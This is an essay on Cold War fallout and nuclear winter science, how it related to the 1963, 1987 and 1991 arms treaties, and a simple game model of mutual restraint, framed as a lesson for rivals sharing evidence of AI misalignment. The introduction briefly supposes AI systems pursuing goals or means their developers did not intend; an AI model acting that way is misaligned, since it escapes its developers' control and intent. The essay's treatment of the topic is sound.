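# Fallout and nuclear winter science between the Cold War rivals, and what it suggests about sharing evidence of AI misalignment

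## Fallout, nuclear winter and the treaties: the background

During the Cold War, scientists in rival countries twice described a danger from nuclear weapons that would reach people far from any target, including those in the country that set them off. The first, in the 1950s, was fallout from open-air weapons tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Fallout is radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion, sometimes years later and thousands of kilometres away. The second, in the 1980s, was nuclear winter, a severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that, according to climate models, would occur if smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war blocked the sunlight.

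The rivals signed three arms control treaties in the same decades: the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I of 1991. Historians and participants disagree about how much of the science the rivals shared and whether it influenced the treaties. The same questions now apply to artificial intelligence. Rival developers and governments may obtain evidence that AI systems are misaligned, meaning that the systems pursue goals or use means that their developers did not intend and would not approve. They would then have to decide whether to share that evidence with each other.

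Scientists have different kinds of evidence for fallout and nuclear winter. Anyone with a Geiger counter or a chemistry laboratory could find fallout in rain, milk and bone. Nuclear winter has never happened, so scientists' knowledge of it comes from models, volcanic eruptions and large fires.

### How fallout travels

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter radioactive ones, called fission products. The fireball vaporises them along with the bomb casing and, if the explosion is close to the ground, a lot of soil or rock. As the cloud rises and cools, the vapour condenses into particles. Where a particle lands depends mostly on its size and how high the cloud carried it.

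The heaviest grains of fallout land within hours, downwind of the explosion. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* describes a fine, sandy ash of irradiated coral falling on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, some 90 miles away, and on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, 100 miles away. Both were well outside the area the Americans had closed to shipping. The test contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

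Finer particles stay up longer. Those in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, come down with rain over days or weeks, mostly in the band of latitudes where the explosion took place. Above it is the stratosphere, where no rain forms. According to the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the fireball of a weapon above one megaton rises through the troposphere into the stratosphere, and that of a weapon between 100 kilotons and one megaton reaches partly into it. Debris at that height typically takes about a year to fall, and by then winds have spread it over much of the globe.

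Most fission products decay within hours or days, so fast fallout from the troposphere gives the people under it more radiation than slow fallout from the stratosphere does. But slow fallout reaches nearly everyone, and by the time it lands it consists largely of the few products that last for decades. Before the hydrogen bomb, few explosions were powerful enough to put much debris into the stratosphere.

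Strontium-90 became the best known of these products. It loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years and behaves chemically much like calcium. Rain carries it onto pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of the strontium passes into their milk, though less readily than calcium does. People who drink the milk store some of the strontium in their bones, where it irradiates the bone and marrow for years. Children take up the most because their skeletons are still growing.

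Iodine-131 follows the same route from grass to milk but ends up in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that collects iodine. Its half-life is only eight days, so the danger comes in the first weeks after a test, particularly from fresh milk. If the milk is made into powder or cheese and stored for 80 days, about a thousandth of the iodine-131 remains. On Rongelap, according to Atomic Archive, it built up rapidly in the young children's thyroids.

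Unlike fission products, carbon-14 forms when neutrons escaping from the explosion strike nitrogen in the surrounding air. This radioactive carbon joins with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which plants absorb. Animals eat the plants, and the carbon spreads through the tissues of all living things. Each person receives only a very small dose a year, but carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so it will expose a great many people over a very long time. An estimate of the total harm therefore depends almost entirely on whether such small doses do any harm, which scientists disputed throughout the 1950s.

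### From burning cities to failed harvests

Until 1982, scientists studying the global after-effects of nuclear war had focused mainly on fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Nuclear fireballs are hot enough to make nitrogen in the air burn, and the resulting nitrogen oxides destroy the stratospheric ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would remove 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. That worry then receded somewhat, because both sides were replacing their largest warheads with larger numbers of smaller ones, whose clouds don't rise as high.

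The first estimates of how much smoke a nuclear war would produce came about almost by accident. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, and John Birks, an American one, were writing about the chemistry of the air after a nuclear war for *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. They suspected that the fires would cause a vast photochemical smog, which needs sunlight to form. Birks and Stephens (1986) later recounted in *Possible Toxic Environments Following a Nuclear War* that Crutzen and Birks made the estimates because they worried that smoke might block the light. They concluded, in work published in 1982, that there would be enough smoke to darken the sky over much of the hemisphere. They did not calculate the effect on temperatures.

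Nuclear winter would start with burning cities, which are full of fuel such as wood, oil, asphalt, rubber and plastics. A warhead exploding in the air above a city can set fire to a large area at once. The kind of smoke also matters. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), an assessment by an international scientific committee, stressed that smoke from flaming fires is rich in elemental carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. The dust that a ground explosion throws up is paler and absorbs much less sunlight per gram.

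The soot then has to get high enough to stay up. An ordinary city fire sends its smoke into the troposphere, but if separate fires merge into a firestorm, the rising column may carry some of the soot into the lower stratosphere. At Hiroshima, 5 to 10 centimetres of black rain fell in the hours after the bombing, and some critics argued that rain from clouds forming over burning cities would wash out much of the smoke before it spread. Birks and Stephens called this one of the hotly debated objections to the theory. Lacking better evidence, modellers commonly assumed that rain would promptly remove about half of the smoke. Soot that survives the first days absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, to heights where rain can't remove it.

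The ground below the smoke cools because soot blocks incoming visible light but lets through much of the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat. Birks and Stephens described this as the exact opposite of the greenhouse effect. The middle of a continent cools most. The sea holds so much heat that its surface would cool by a few degrees at most, and it would moderate coastal temperatures. A summer war would do more damage than a winter one because there is more sunlight to lose and crops are growing.

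A small drop in average temperature can ruin crops. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, a volcano in what is now Indonesia, cooled the globe by about 1°C on average, and Europe and America had hard frosts in 1816, which became known as the year without a summer. Sagan wrote that a cooling of 1°C would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada, and that one of 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and corn in the United States even if every tractor and railway still worked. Hunger would spread beyond the warring countries, because much of the grain that other nations import comes from the northern mid-latitudes. Sagan gave the example of Japan, which bought 75 percent of its food abroad. This last step is harder to model than the ones before it because it involves judgements about trade, storage and social order as well as physics.

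### The TTAPS base case

Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the study that gave nuclear winter its name in *Science* on 23 December 1983. It is known by their initials, TTAPS. They had been re-examining the Academy's 1975 findings when they heard of the smoke estimates, and they expanded their work to include them. They already had suitable models, which they had built to study volcanic dust. Sagan traced the work back to research on the atmosphere of Mars.

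NASA's abstract of the paper, *Nuclear winter*, lists three linked models. The first is a war scenario that sets how many warheads explode, their yields, the kinds of target they explode over, and how much smoke and dust each raises to each height. The second model uses those amounts to follow the particles as they clump together, sink or come down with rain. The third calculates how much sunlight the remaining cloud absorbs at each level, how much heat the ground and the air give off, and the resulting temperatures.

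TTAPS ran several dozen scenarios. In the base case, 10,400 warheads explode with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, about a third of what the two superpowers then held. About 57 percent of the yield goes off at the surface, mainly against hardened military targets, and 20 percent falls on urban or industrial areas. The fires produce about 225 million tons of smoke, of which 5 percent rises straight into the stratosphere.

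Most of that smoke comes from burning suburbs, according to Sagan's notes to the scenarios. In the base case, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burn, losing 10 grams of material per square centimetre. Of that material, 1.1 percent becomes smoke that rises, about 13 million tons. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs lose only 1.5 grams per square centimetre, but 3.6 percent of it becomes smoke, about 124 million tons. Forest and grassland fires supply most of the rest. All these inputs were estimates, and an error in one changes the smoke from that kind of fire proportionally. If suburbs held half as much fuel, they would give off half as much smoke, and the base-case total would fall by some 60 million tons, or a little over a quarter.

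The results appear in the paper's abstract, which the Soviet physics journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk* carried in 1991 with the names transliterated, so that Turco became Turko. For many wars of several thousand megatons, Turko, Toon and colleagues (1991), in *Nuclear Winter*, gave average light levels of a few percent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25°C. The smoke and dust would circle the Earth within one or two weeks. In the base case, people in the northern mid-latitudes who were far from any target would also receive up to 50 rads of radiation from fallout outside their bodies, and probably at least as much again from what they ate, drank and breathed. (A rad is a unit of absorbed dose. Sagan put the average lethal dose, taken all at once and with excellent medical care, at about 450.)

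The scenario that drew the most attention was far smaller, with a thousand 100-kiloton warheads (100 megatons in all) exploding over the centres of 100 cities. Although this is less than 1 percent of the strategic arsenals' yield, temperatures in the model still fall below freezing for months, even in summer. Sagan inferred from runs like these a very rough threshold for severe effects of a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 million tons of smoke released more or less at once.

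The model was one-dimensional, following a single column of air upwards from the ground, with no winds to carry smoke or heat sideways, and it treated land and ocean separately. Sagan acknowledged that real winds would bring in warmer sea air and might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, turning a drop of 40°C into one of 30°C. He also listed simplifications that would have made the model understate the cooling. For instance, it let rain wash smoke out of the whole troposphere, although the upper part may be very dry. *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by the same five authors, described the original coolings as first-order estimates. By then, general circulation models, which simulate winds, temperature and rain in three dimensions, had given smaller coolings. Soviet modellers had begun running their own calculations in 1983. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a 2024 literature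 review from Johns Hopkins APL, the original paper set off a fierce debate, which went on for the rest of the decade.

A common objection to the theory of nuclear winter is that the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere by 1963, and nobody noticed any cooling. Sagan replied that the tests were spread over many years and took place above scrub desert, coral atolls, tundra and wasteland, where they set no fires. If he was right, the tests were not evidence for or against nuclear winter.

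### How much sunlight gets through

The darkening can be checked on paper. The share of direct sunlight that passes through a layer of smoke is

share = exp(−optical depth)

where optical depth measures how opaque the layer is. For smoke that mainly absorbs light and is spread evenly,

optical depth = smoke mass × absorption per gram ÷ area

Absorption per gram is the area, in square metres, over which one gram of smoke can block light. Birks and Stephens report a calculation in which 200 million tons of smoke, spread over the middle half of the Northern Hemisphere (about 127 million square kilometres), would absorb more than 99 percent of the sunlight. That is 1.57 grams of smoke above each square metre. For less than 1 percent of the light to get through, the optical depth must exceed 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by 1.57 gives a minimum absorption of about 2.9 square metres per gram.

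The base case has 225 million tons of smoke, or 2.25 × 10¹⁴ grams. The Northern Hemisphere covers 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre has 0.88 grams of smoke above it. Multiplying that by 2.9 gives an optical depth of about 2.6, and exp(−2.6) is about 0.07, so about 7 percent of the sunlight reaches the ground when the Sun is directly overhead. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light travels twice as far through the smoke and only about half a percent reaches the ground. Averaged over a day, this fits the few percent that TTAPS reported.

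Because the relation is exponential, the share of sunlight that gets through is very sensitive to the amount of smoke. If rain removes half the smoke in the first days, the optical depth drops to 1.3 and the share of overhead sunlight rises from 7 percent to 27 percent. At Sagan's threshold of 100 million tons, the share is about a third. Two teams could therefore agree on all the physics but predict quite different amounts of sunlight because they differ by a factor of two over how much of a city burns or how much soot the rain removes.

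### What the treaties banned or cut

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty did not limit weapons, and all three countries continued testing underground. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

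Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, both stationed within reach of European cities. By the 1991 deadline the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's work. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let each country keep the nuclear devices it removed from the warheads.

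START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, covered the long-range forces that the two countries aimed at each other's territory. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers carrying 6,000 warheads. Each side then had a little over 10,000 warheads by the treaty's counting rules, and had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet the limits. The real totals could exceed 6,000, because a bomber loaded with many gravity bombs counted as one warhead.

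| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 1954 | Castle Bravo test contaminates Rongelap and the *Lucky Dragon* |
| November 1958 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspend testing |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes atmospheric tests; the United States resumes underground tests the same month and atmospheric ones in April 1962 |
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 5 August 1963 | Signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in force from 10 October |
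| 1975 | US National Academy of Sciences reports on ozone loss after a nuclear war |
| 1982 | Crutzen and Birks publish their smoke estimate in *Ambio* |
| April 1983 | Almost 100 scientists review the TTAPS findings in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| 31 October 1983 | Public announcement of the findings at a conference in Washington |
| 23 December 1983 | *Science* publishes TTAPS |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
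| 8 December 1987 | Signing of the INF Treaty, in force from 1 June 1988 |
| 31 July 1991 | Signing of START I, in force from 5 December 1994 |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

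## Four accounts of what the science did

All three treaties followed the science that might have influenced them, but the timing alone can't show that the science had any effect. On the findings view, leaders signed because the findings alarmed them. On the interests view, they signed because of crises, costs and military calculations that had little to do with fallout or climate. On the propaganda view, Moscow promoted the science to hold back Western arms. On the contacts view, the ties between scientists mattered more than their results, because those ties gave governments trusted channels and workable proposals. These accounts can overlap, since a government can use a true finding as propaganda, but each would lead us to expect different records in the archives.

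### The findings view

The historian Toshihiro Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* (2020) that concern about fallout helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty. He describes a "politics of risk", a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the harm was, whether people should have to accept it, and what governments should do about it. In his account, leaders did not simply act on a danger that scientists had discovered.

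In the early years of testing, according to Higuchi, the American, British and Soviet governments defined the danger to the public as acute illness near the test sites, so a very small dose to everybody on Earth did not count as a hazard. They also secretly tracked fallout around the world for military intelligence and planning. Geneticists challenged this definition of the danger after the Castle Bravo test in 1954. In 1956, expert committees in the United States and Britain published similarly reassuring conclusions about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Between 1958 and 1960, scientists and citizens in both countries checked local food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials had to admit that their assurances of safety lacked a sufficient scientific basis.

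Campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic responded to the experts' disagreement in 1956 by calling for a suspension of tests as a precaution. Fallout therefore became part of the test-ban debate, and the science could influence the treaty, before anyone agreed on how many people fallout would kill. Higuchi concludes that the treaty began as an arms control proposal and acquired a second purpose, limiting radioactive pollution.

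If Higuchi is right, we would expect leaders and their advisers to have raised fallout in private, where they had no audience to impress. We would also expect their concern to have lasted after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in September 1961. Higuchi accepts that the resumption, which the United States soon matched, looks like indifference, but he maintains that some leaders and advisers still found fallout morally objectionable.

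The historian Paul Rubinson makes a more limited claim about nuclear winter. According to Knoblauch's (2014) review of his article on antinuclear protest in the 1980s, Rubinson argues that the theory allowed scientists in both countries to challenge what their governments told the public. Congress largely ignored it, but some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. Rubinson lists nuclear winter among the causes of the Cold War's end, along with human rights, mutually assured destruction, democracy and glasnost (Gorbachev's policy of openness). Lawrence Badash, who wrote a comprehensive history of the episode, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy.

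The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022) gives the boldest version of the findings view. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, honoured eight people for discovering and popularising nuclear winter: Crutzen, Birks, Turco, Toon and Sagan, the *Ambio* editor Jeannie Peterson, the Soviet modeller Georgiy Stenchikov and the climate scientist Alan Robock. It said that "bilateral scientific acceptance of nuclear winter" had helped persuade both Gorbachev and Reagan to reduce their arsenals, and that both men had credited the discovery with helping to end the arms race.

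This account combines four claims: scientists on both sides accepted the theory, both leaders learned of it, it changed what they wanted, and that change led to smaller arsenals. The institute's announcement quotes neither leader on nuclear winter and cites no document. Two universities connected with the winners repeated the claim, but they don't add independent support. UCLA's *Future of Life Institute honors Richard Turco and other 'nuclear winter' pioneers* put it slightly more strongly, describing the discovery as "motivating an end" to the arms race. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), which names a video called *The Story of Nuclear Winter* as its source, says acceptance on both sides helped persuade the leaders that a nuclear war can never be won and must never be fought. Reagan had already used almost exactly those words in a radio address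 in April 1982, eighteen months before Sagan announced the TTAPS findings, so nuclear winter may have strengthened his belief but can't have been its source.

The institute's claim requires more evidence than Rubinson's. If it is true, the findings should have reached both Reagan and Gorbachev, and they should appear in documents from before the decisions to cut arsenals. Interviews from years later, including Gorbachev's, are weaker evidence, because a retired leader may have forgotten his reasons or prefer to give more attractive ones.

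### The interests view

Governments might have signed the same treaties if nobody had measured fallout or modelled smoke. In 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had just brought the superpowers close to war, and both had reason to show that they could deal with each other. Each had already tested many weapons, so a ban would hold them back less than it would a country still developing its first bomb. They could also detect atmospheric tests from outside each other's territory, whereas a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake.

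*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) attributes the treaty's exemption of underground tests to mutual suspicion over verification, a reason unrelated to fallout. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could make an explosion's seismic signal 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern, a claim the three physicists consider exaggerated. The Soviets feared the large annual quota of on-site inspections that Washington was demanding.

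The treaty's terms alone can't settle the matter, because governments worried about fallout and governments unable to verify anything more would both have banned tests in the air and allowed them underground. The offers governments made during the negotiations are more informative. If only verification mattered, negotiators should have regarded an atmospheric ban as second best and turned to it when talks on inspection failed. If fallout mattered too, some of them should have wanted an atmospheric ban for its own sake. According to Higuchi, Britain and the United States decided to seek an atmospheric ban because the public had stopped trusting official assurances about safety and American opponents of arms control had worked out how to contain fallout by testing underground.

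Some holders of the interests view credit American pressure for what happened in the 1980s. *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams's (2001) review of a book of the same name, describes this account in order to dispute it. In the account, Reagan ran up a three-trillion-dollar deficit in military spending and promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed missile defence in space, so that the Soviet Union would bankrupt itself trying to compete. In another version, which doesn't depend on American strategy, the Soviet economy was doing badly and a new leader had good reason to look for cheaper security.

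If interests explain the treaties, the timing of the treaties should follow crises, budgets and changes of leadership, and new findings should have little effect on it. The limits should reflect what each side could afford and verify. START I seems to fit, because its ceiling of 6,000 warheads on each side was far above Sagan's rough threshold of a few hundred explosions over cities. Leaders cutting their arsenals mainly to prevent a nuclear winter would have needed much deeper cuts, although they might have seen the treaty as a first step.

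Almost anything can count as an interest, which is a problem for the interests view. Parents who worried about strontium-90 in milk could vote, so a president who banned tests to please them was both serving his own interests and responding to the findings. The view is a real alternative only if it is limited to reasons that would have existed without the science. Knoblauch suggests a mix of interests and science in Gorbachev's case, where a weak economy could hardly support Soviet military commitments and nuclear winter may have given him one more reason to scale them back.

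### The propaganda view

Leon Goure, an analyst at the defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation, gave the most forceful statement of this view in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985), written for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. He argued that Soviet officials saw the theory mainly as a political opportunity to strengthen antinuclear movements in the West, turn scientists and the public there against American weapons programmes, and win support for Soviet arms control proposals. He pointed to a May 1983 speech by Boris Ponomarev, a candidate member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. In Goure's reading, Ponomarev made clear that Soviet scientists' primary mission on this subject was political.

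Such a campaign needed only the appearance of Soviet confirmation. Independent Soviet war scenarios or soot measurements might have contradicted the American ones, so Moscow had no reason to produce them. Goure claimed that Soviet scientists had taken their scenarios and soot values from Crutzen and Birks and from TTAPS, and had not responded to requests from Sagan and others for data on Soviet nuclear tests and large fires. He also noted that nobody had published criticism of the theory in the Soviet Union, while American scientists were criticising it openly.

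Some of Goure's best evidence is what Soviet officials told their own citizens. In July 1984 the journal *Military Knowledge* published a directive for civil defence instructors. It approved of scientists telling the world how terrible a nuclear war would be, but warned that this knowledge must not "morally disarm" the Soviet people. In March 1984 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences said on television that a nuclear war might make the world uninhabitable, and in the same speech urged his colleagues to develop defence technology. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy, told a Washington forum that protection against nuclear weapons was unrealistic, but Radio Moscow soon explained to listeners why the country kept improving its civil defence. Goure found no sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy or weapons programmes.

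The propaganda view predicts alarm abroad and reassurance at home, borrowed data, no public dissent and no change in Soviet forces. Goure reported all of these, but he worked from published sources and from conversations with Soviet scientists at a seminar in Italy in 1983. He allowed that a secret research programme might exist, and he could not have seen any private briefings of the leadership either. He also finished in June 1985, three months after Gorbachev took power, so he could say almost nothing about Gorbachev's policies. A continued build-up also does not prove that Soviet leaders disbelieved the theory, because a government that feared nuclear winter might still strengthen its forces to deter a nuclear war.

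Goure said he was not assessing whether the theory was correct, and its promoters' motives don't show whether it was. Higuchi writes that in the 1950s a coalition of Soviet physicists and geneticists assisted the Kremlin's test-ban propaganda. The geneticists were also fighting Lysenkoism, an officially favoured doctrine that rejected modern genetics. By warning that radiation damaged genes, they could defend their science and help the campaign while believing everything they said.

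The nuclear winter theory could also be awkward for Moscow. According to Knoblauch's summary of Rubinson, the Soviet dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his Moscow Trust Group held demonstrations to publicise the theory as a threat to people under either system. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism". Their refusal to inform the public about nuclear winter supports Goure's account, in which Moscow gave different messages to different audiences. But the regime was alarmed when its own citizens took up the argument, which suggests that it did not fully control a theory it had helped to spread.

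People in the West used the theory politically as well. Badash (2001) argued that the Reagan administration had adopted nuclear winter as a reason for maintaining deterrence and even for SDI. Brian Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, called the theory a "tool" both for the peace movement, which used it to argue for disarmament, and for defenders of existing military policy, who minimised its relevance. He also thought some of the scientists' technical choices had helped the case for disarmament. The TTAPS scenarios produced fairly similar amounts of soot from wars of very different sizes, so the result seemed less sensitive to targeting than it might have been. A sharp threshold was convenient for anyone who wanted to cut arsenals below it. Martin found similar habits among the critics, who asked how likely a nuclear winter was, while the theory's proponents tried to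 show that it was possible. Each group chose its evidence accordingly.

### The contacts view

Scientists may have influenced governments through the relationships they formed, regardless of what their models showed. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied networks that crossed the Iron Curtain, including the Pugwash movement of scientists and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. He used Russian archives and interviews to examine Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concluded that the networks were sometimes crucial in encouraging moderate rather than hard-line responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

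Evangelista links this influence to the way a state is organised. Outsiders may find it hard to reach the leader of a centralised state, but if they do, policy can change quickly. Gorbachev, for example, could simply announce a halt to Soviet nuclear testing, and the halt began on 6 August 1985. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a conditional moratorium a year later, but its supporters needed another six years to win over enough senators, and President Bush signed a moratorium into law only in October 1992.

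von Hippel and colleagues took part in these exchanges. After Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, Velikhov formed a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed missile defence. They did, and a series of visits followed. The committee's studies advised the Soviet government to counter SDI with cheaper measures instead of copying it. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became one of his close advisers.

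In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, the American physicist Thomas Cochran proposed that the Soviet Academy and his own environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, jointly run seismic stations around the two countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July. American negotiators had also been arguing that only intrusive inspection could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. In 1989, Soviet and American scientists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, and a Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter picked up signs of the ship's nuclear warheads from 70 metres away.

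None of this work required a climate model. Nuclear winter could have helped bring the scientists together without causing any of their governments' later agreements. If so, the scientists' proposals should appear in policy soon after they gained access to a leader. The scientists should also have had the most influence where they offered something practical, such as a way to verify a ban.

Abrams finds Evangelista's case strong but claims only that the groups were responsible "at least in part" for Gorbachev's positions. That caution seems right. Leaders choose their advisers, and Gorbachev may have listened to Velikhov because he already wanted to disarm. The three physicists are also recounting their own achievements, partly to encourage younger colleagues to try something similar.

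Velikhov is important to both the propaganda view and the contacts view. Goure called him the most prominent Soviet spokesman on nuclear winter and considered his campaign against SDI more propaganda. Von Hippel and colleagues saw him as the man who persuaded his government to let Americans in. In 1987 he arranged for an American delegation to visit a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington said violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down. Velikhov would hardly have risked the visit if he had meant only to weaken the West, but an American reading his public statements in 1984 could not have known it was coming.

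### A small model of restraint

A simple game illustrates how findings about a shared danger might affect rivals, though its numbers are not estimates of anything in the Cold War. Two sides each choose whether to continue an activity, such as nuclear testing, or to restrain themselves. A side that continues alone gains an advantage *a*. A side that restrains itself alone loses *b*. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead. Each side that continues also does harm *h* to itself and to its rival.

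Suppose *a* and *b* are both 4. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. If only one continues, it gets 4 − *h* and its rival gets −4 − *h*. If both continue, each suffers the harm from both programmes and gets −2*h*.

| Harm *h* | Both restrain | Continuing alone | Restraining alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −6 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −10 |

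When *h* is 3, each side does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 rather than 0 if the rival stops, and −6 rather than −7 if the rival continues. So both continue and end up with −6. If both kept a deal to stop, each would get 0, which is better by 6, or 2*h*. But either could gain 1 by cheating while the other complied, so they would need some way to check compliance.

When *h* is 1, a deal saves each side only 2, and the gain from cheating is 3. As *h* rises towards 4, a deal becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, but neither side would stop without a deal. Above 4, each side would stop even without a deal, because continuing does it more harm than the advantage is worth. When *h* is 5, for example, a side whose rival has stopped gets −1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If the rival continues, it gets −10 by continuing and −9 by stopping.

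On the findings view, new evidence raised the leaders' estimates of *h*. On the interests view, *h* hardly mattered, and what changed was that the advantage from continuing fell or deals became easier to check. The propaganda view applies when the two sides believe different things. Suppose the true harm is 1, but one side convinces the other that it is 5. The convinced side stops, and the other continues alone and gets 3 instead of −2. Each side knows that the other could profit from a false alarm, so each has reason to distrust its rival's warnings and want its own evidence.

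Contacts can matter even if they change nobody's estimate of the harm. Suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 5 and *h* is 4. If its rival stops, a side prefers to stop too, because continuing alone would bring −1. But if the rival continues, stopping brings −9 and continuing −8. So both may stop or both may continue, depending on what each expects the other to do. Scientists with seismometers at the rival's test site could change those expectations.

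Now suppose that the rivals find a way to continue with *h* close to zero. Continuing alone still gains 4, and stopping alone still loses 4. But if both continue, each gets about 0, the same as if both had stopped, so a wider ban would gain them almost nothing and the pressure for one disappears. Higuchi describes something similar after 1963, when underground testing hid from the public the damage that the continuing arms race did to health and the environment. The model leaves out that remaining damage, the money spent on weapons and the effects on other countries.

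### Harm from testing and harm from war

Fallout fits this model better than nuclear winter does. Some of the fallout from atmospheric tests landed on the countries that conducted them. The testing itself caused the harm, so governments could reduce it by testing less or testing underground, even if they agreed on nothing else.

Building a warhead doesn't darken the sky. A nuclear winter would come only from a war, which both governments already wished to avoid. The climatic harm from an arms build-up is therefore an expected harm:

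expected harm = added chance of war × loss if war occurs

Suppose, again for illustration, that a build-up adds one percentage point to the chance of war and that a country would lose 1,000 units in a war. The expected harm from the build-up is 10 units. If nuclear winter doubles the loss to 2,000, the expected harm rises to 20. But leaders who already expected a war to destroy their country might raise their estimate of the loss only to 1,050, which would bring the expected harm to 10.5.

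The finding might also change the chance of war. If fear of nuclear winter made both sides more careful, so that the build-up added only half a percentage point to that chance, the expected harm would again be 10, even with a loss of 2,000. The theory would then be a reason to avoid war but no new reason to disarm. An administration could accept the science and still conclude that it needed its deterrent, as Reagan's did on Badash's reading.

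Nuclear winter would have mattered most to anyone who hoped to win by striking first. Even if an attacker destroyed the enemy's missiles on the ground and escaped retaliation, it could not escape the smoke from fires its own warheads had started. The theory also gave countries outside the conflict a reason to object to both arsenals. Because the cooling depends on the amount of smoke, a government that took the theory seriously could reduce the danger by keeping fewer warheads or aiming fewer of them at cities. Evidence that planners abandoned a first strike, changed their targets or sought deeper cuts because of the smoke would support the findings view. Showing that leaders dreaded nuclear war would not be enough, since they had dreaded it before 1983.

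## Whether Soviet and Western scientists agreed about fallout

Fallout findings could push both superpowers towards a test ban only if each side believed them. Scientists in rival countries could agree on measurements, such as how much strontium-90 was in milk, on how much harm it would do, or on whether governments should stop testing. By 1963 Soviet and Western scientists largely agreed on how much fallout had spread around the world. They had also accepted a common range of estimates of the harm, but it was so wide that a government could use estimates within it to defend testing or to condemn it. On the United Nations committee where they met, they split over policy in 1958 and came closer in 1962.

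### Strontium-90 in soil, milk, bone and teeth

Chemists burned milk, bone or teeth to ash, dissolved the ash in acid and separated out the strontium. They treated soil with acid directly. Strontium-90 decays into yttrium-90, whose radiation is more energetic and easier to count, so they waited about two weeks for the yttrium to build up, then extracted it and counted its decays. They reported the result in picocuries per gram of calcium (a picocurie is about two decays a minute). Because the body treats strontium much like calcium, they could compare milk with bone in this unit.

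Soil retains most of the strontium-90 that falls on it, so it gives a running total. To measure monthly fallout, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, collected it in steel pots in New York and galvanised tubs in Pittsburgh. It published the readings for 1954 to 1957 in *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958). Milk indicates how much strontium-90 people are consuming, but only where they drink a lot of it. The Finnish researcher Inkeri Rytömaa noted that a cow keeps about 95 percent of the strontium in its fodder out of its milk, so cereals contain far more strontium per gram of calcium. Milk supplied about 85 percent of the calcium in the Finnish diet but only half of adults' strontium-90.

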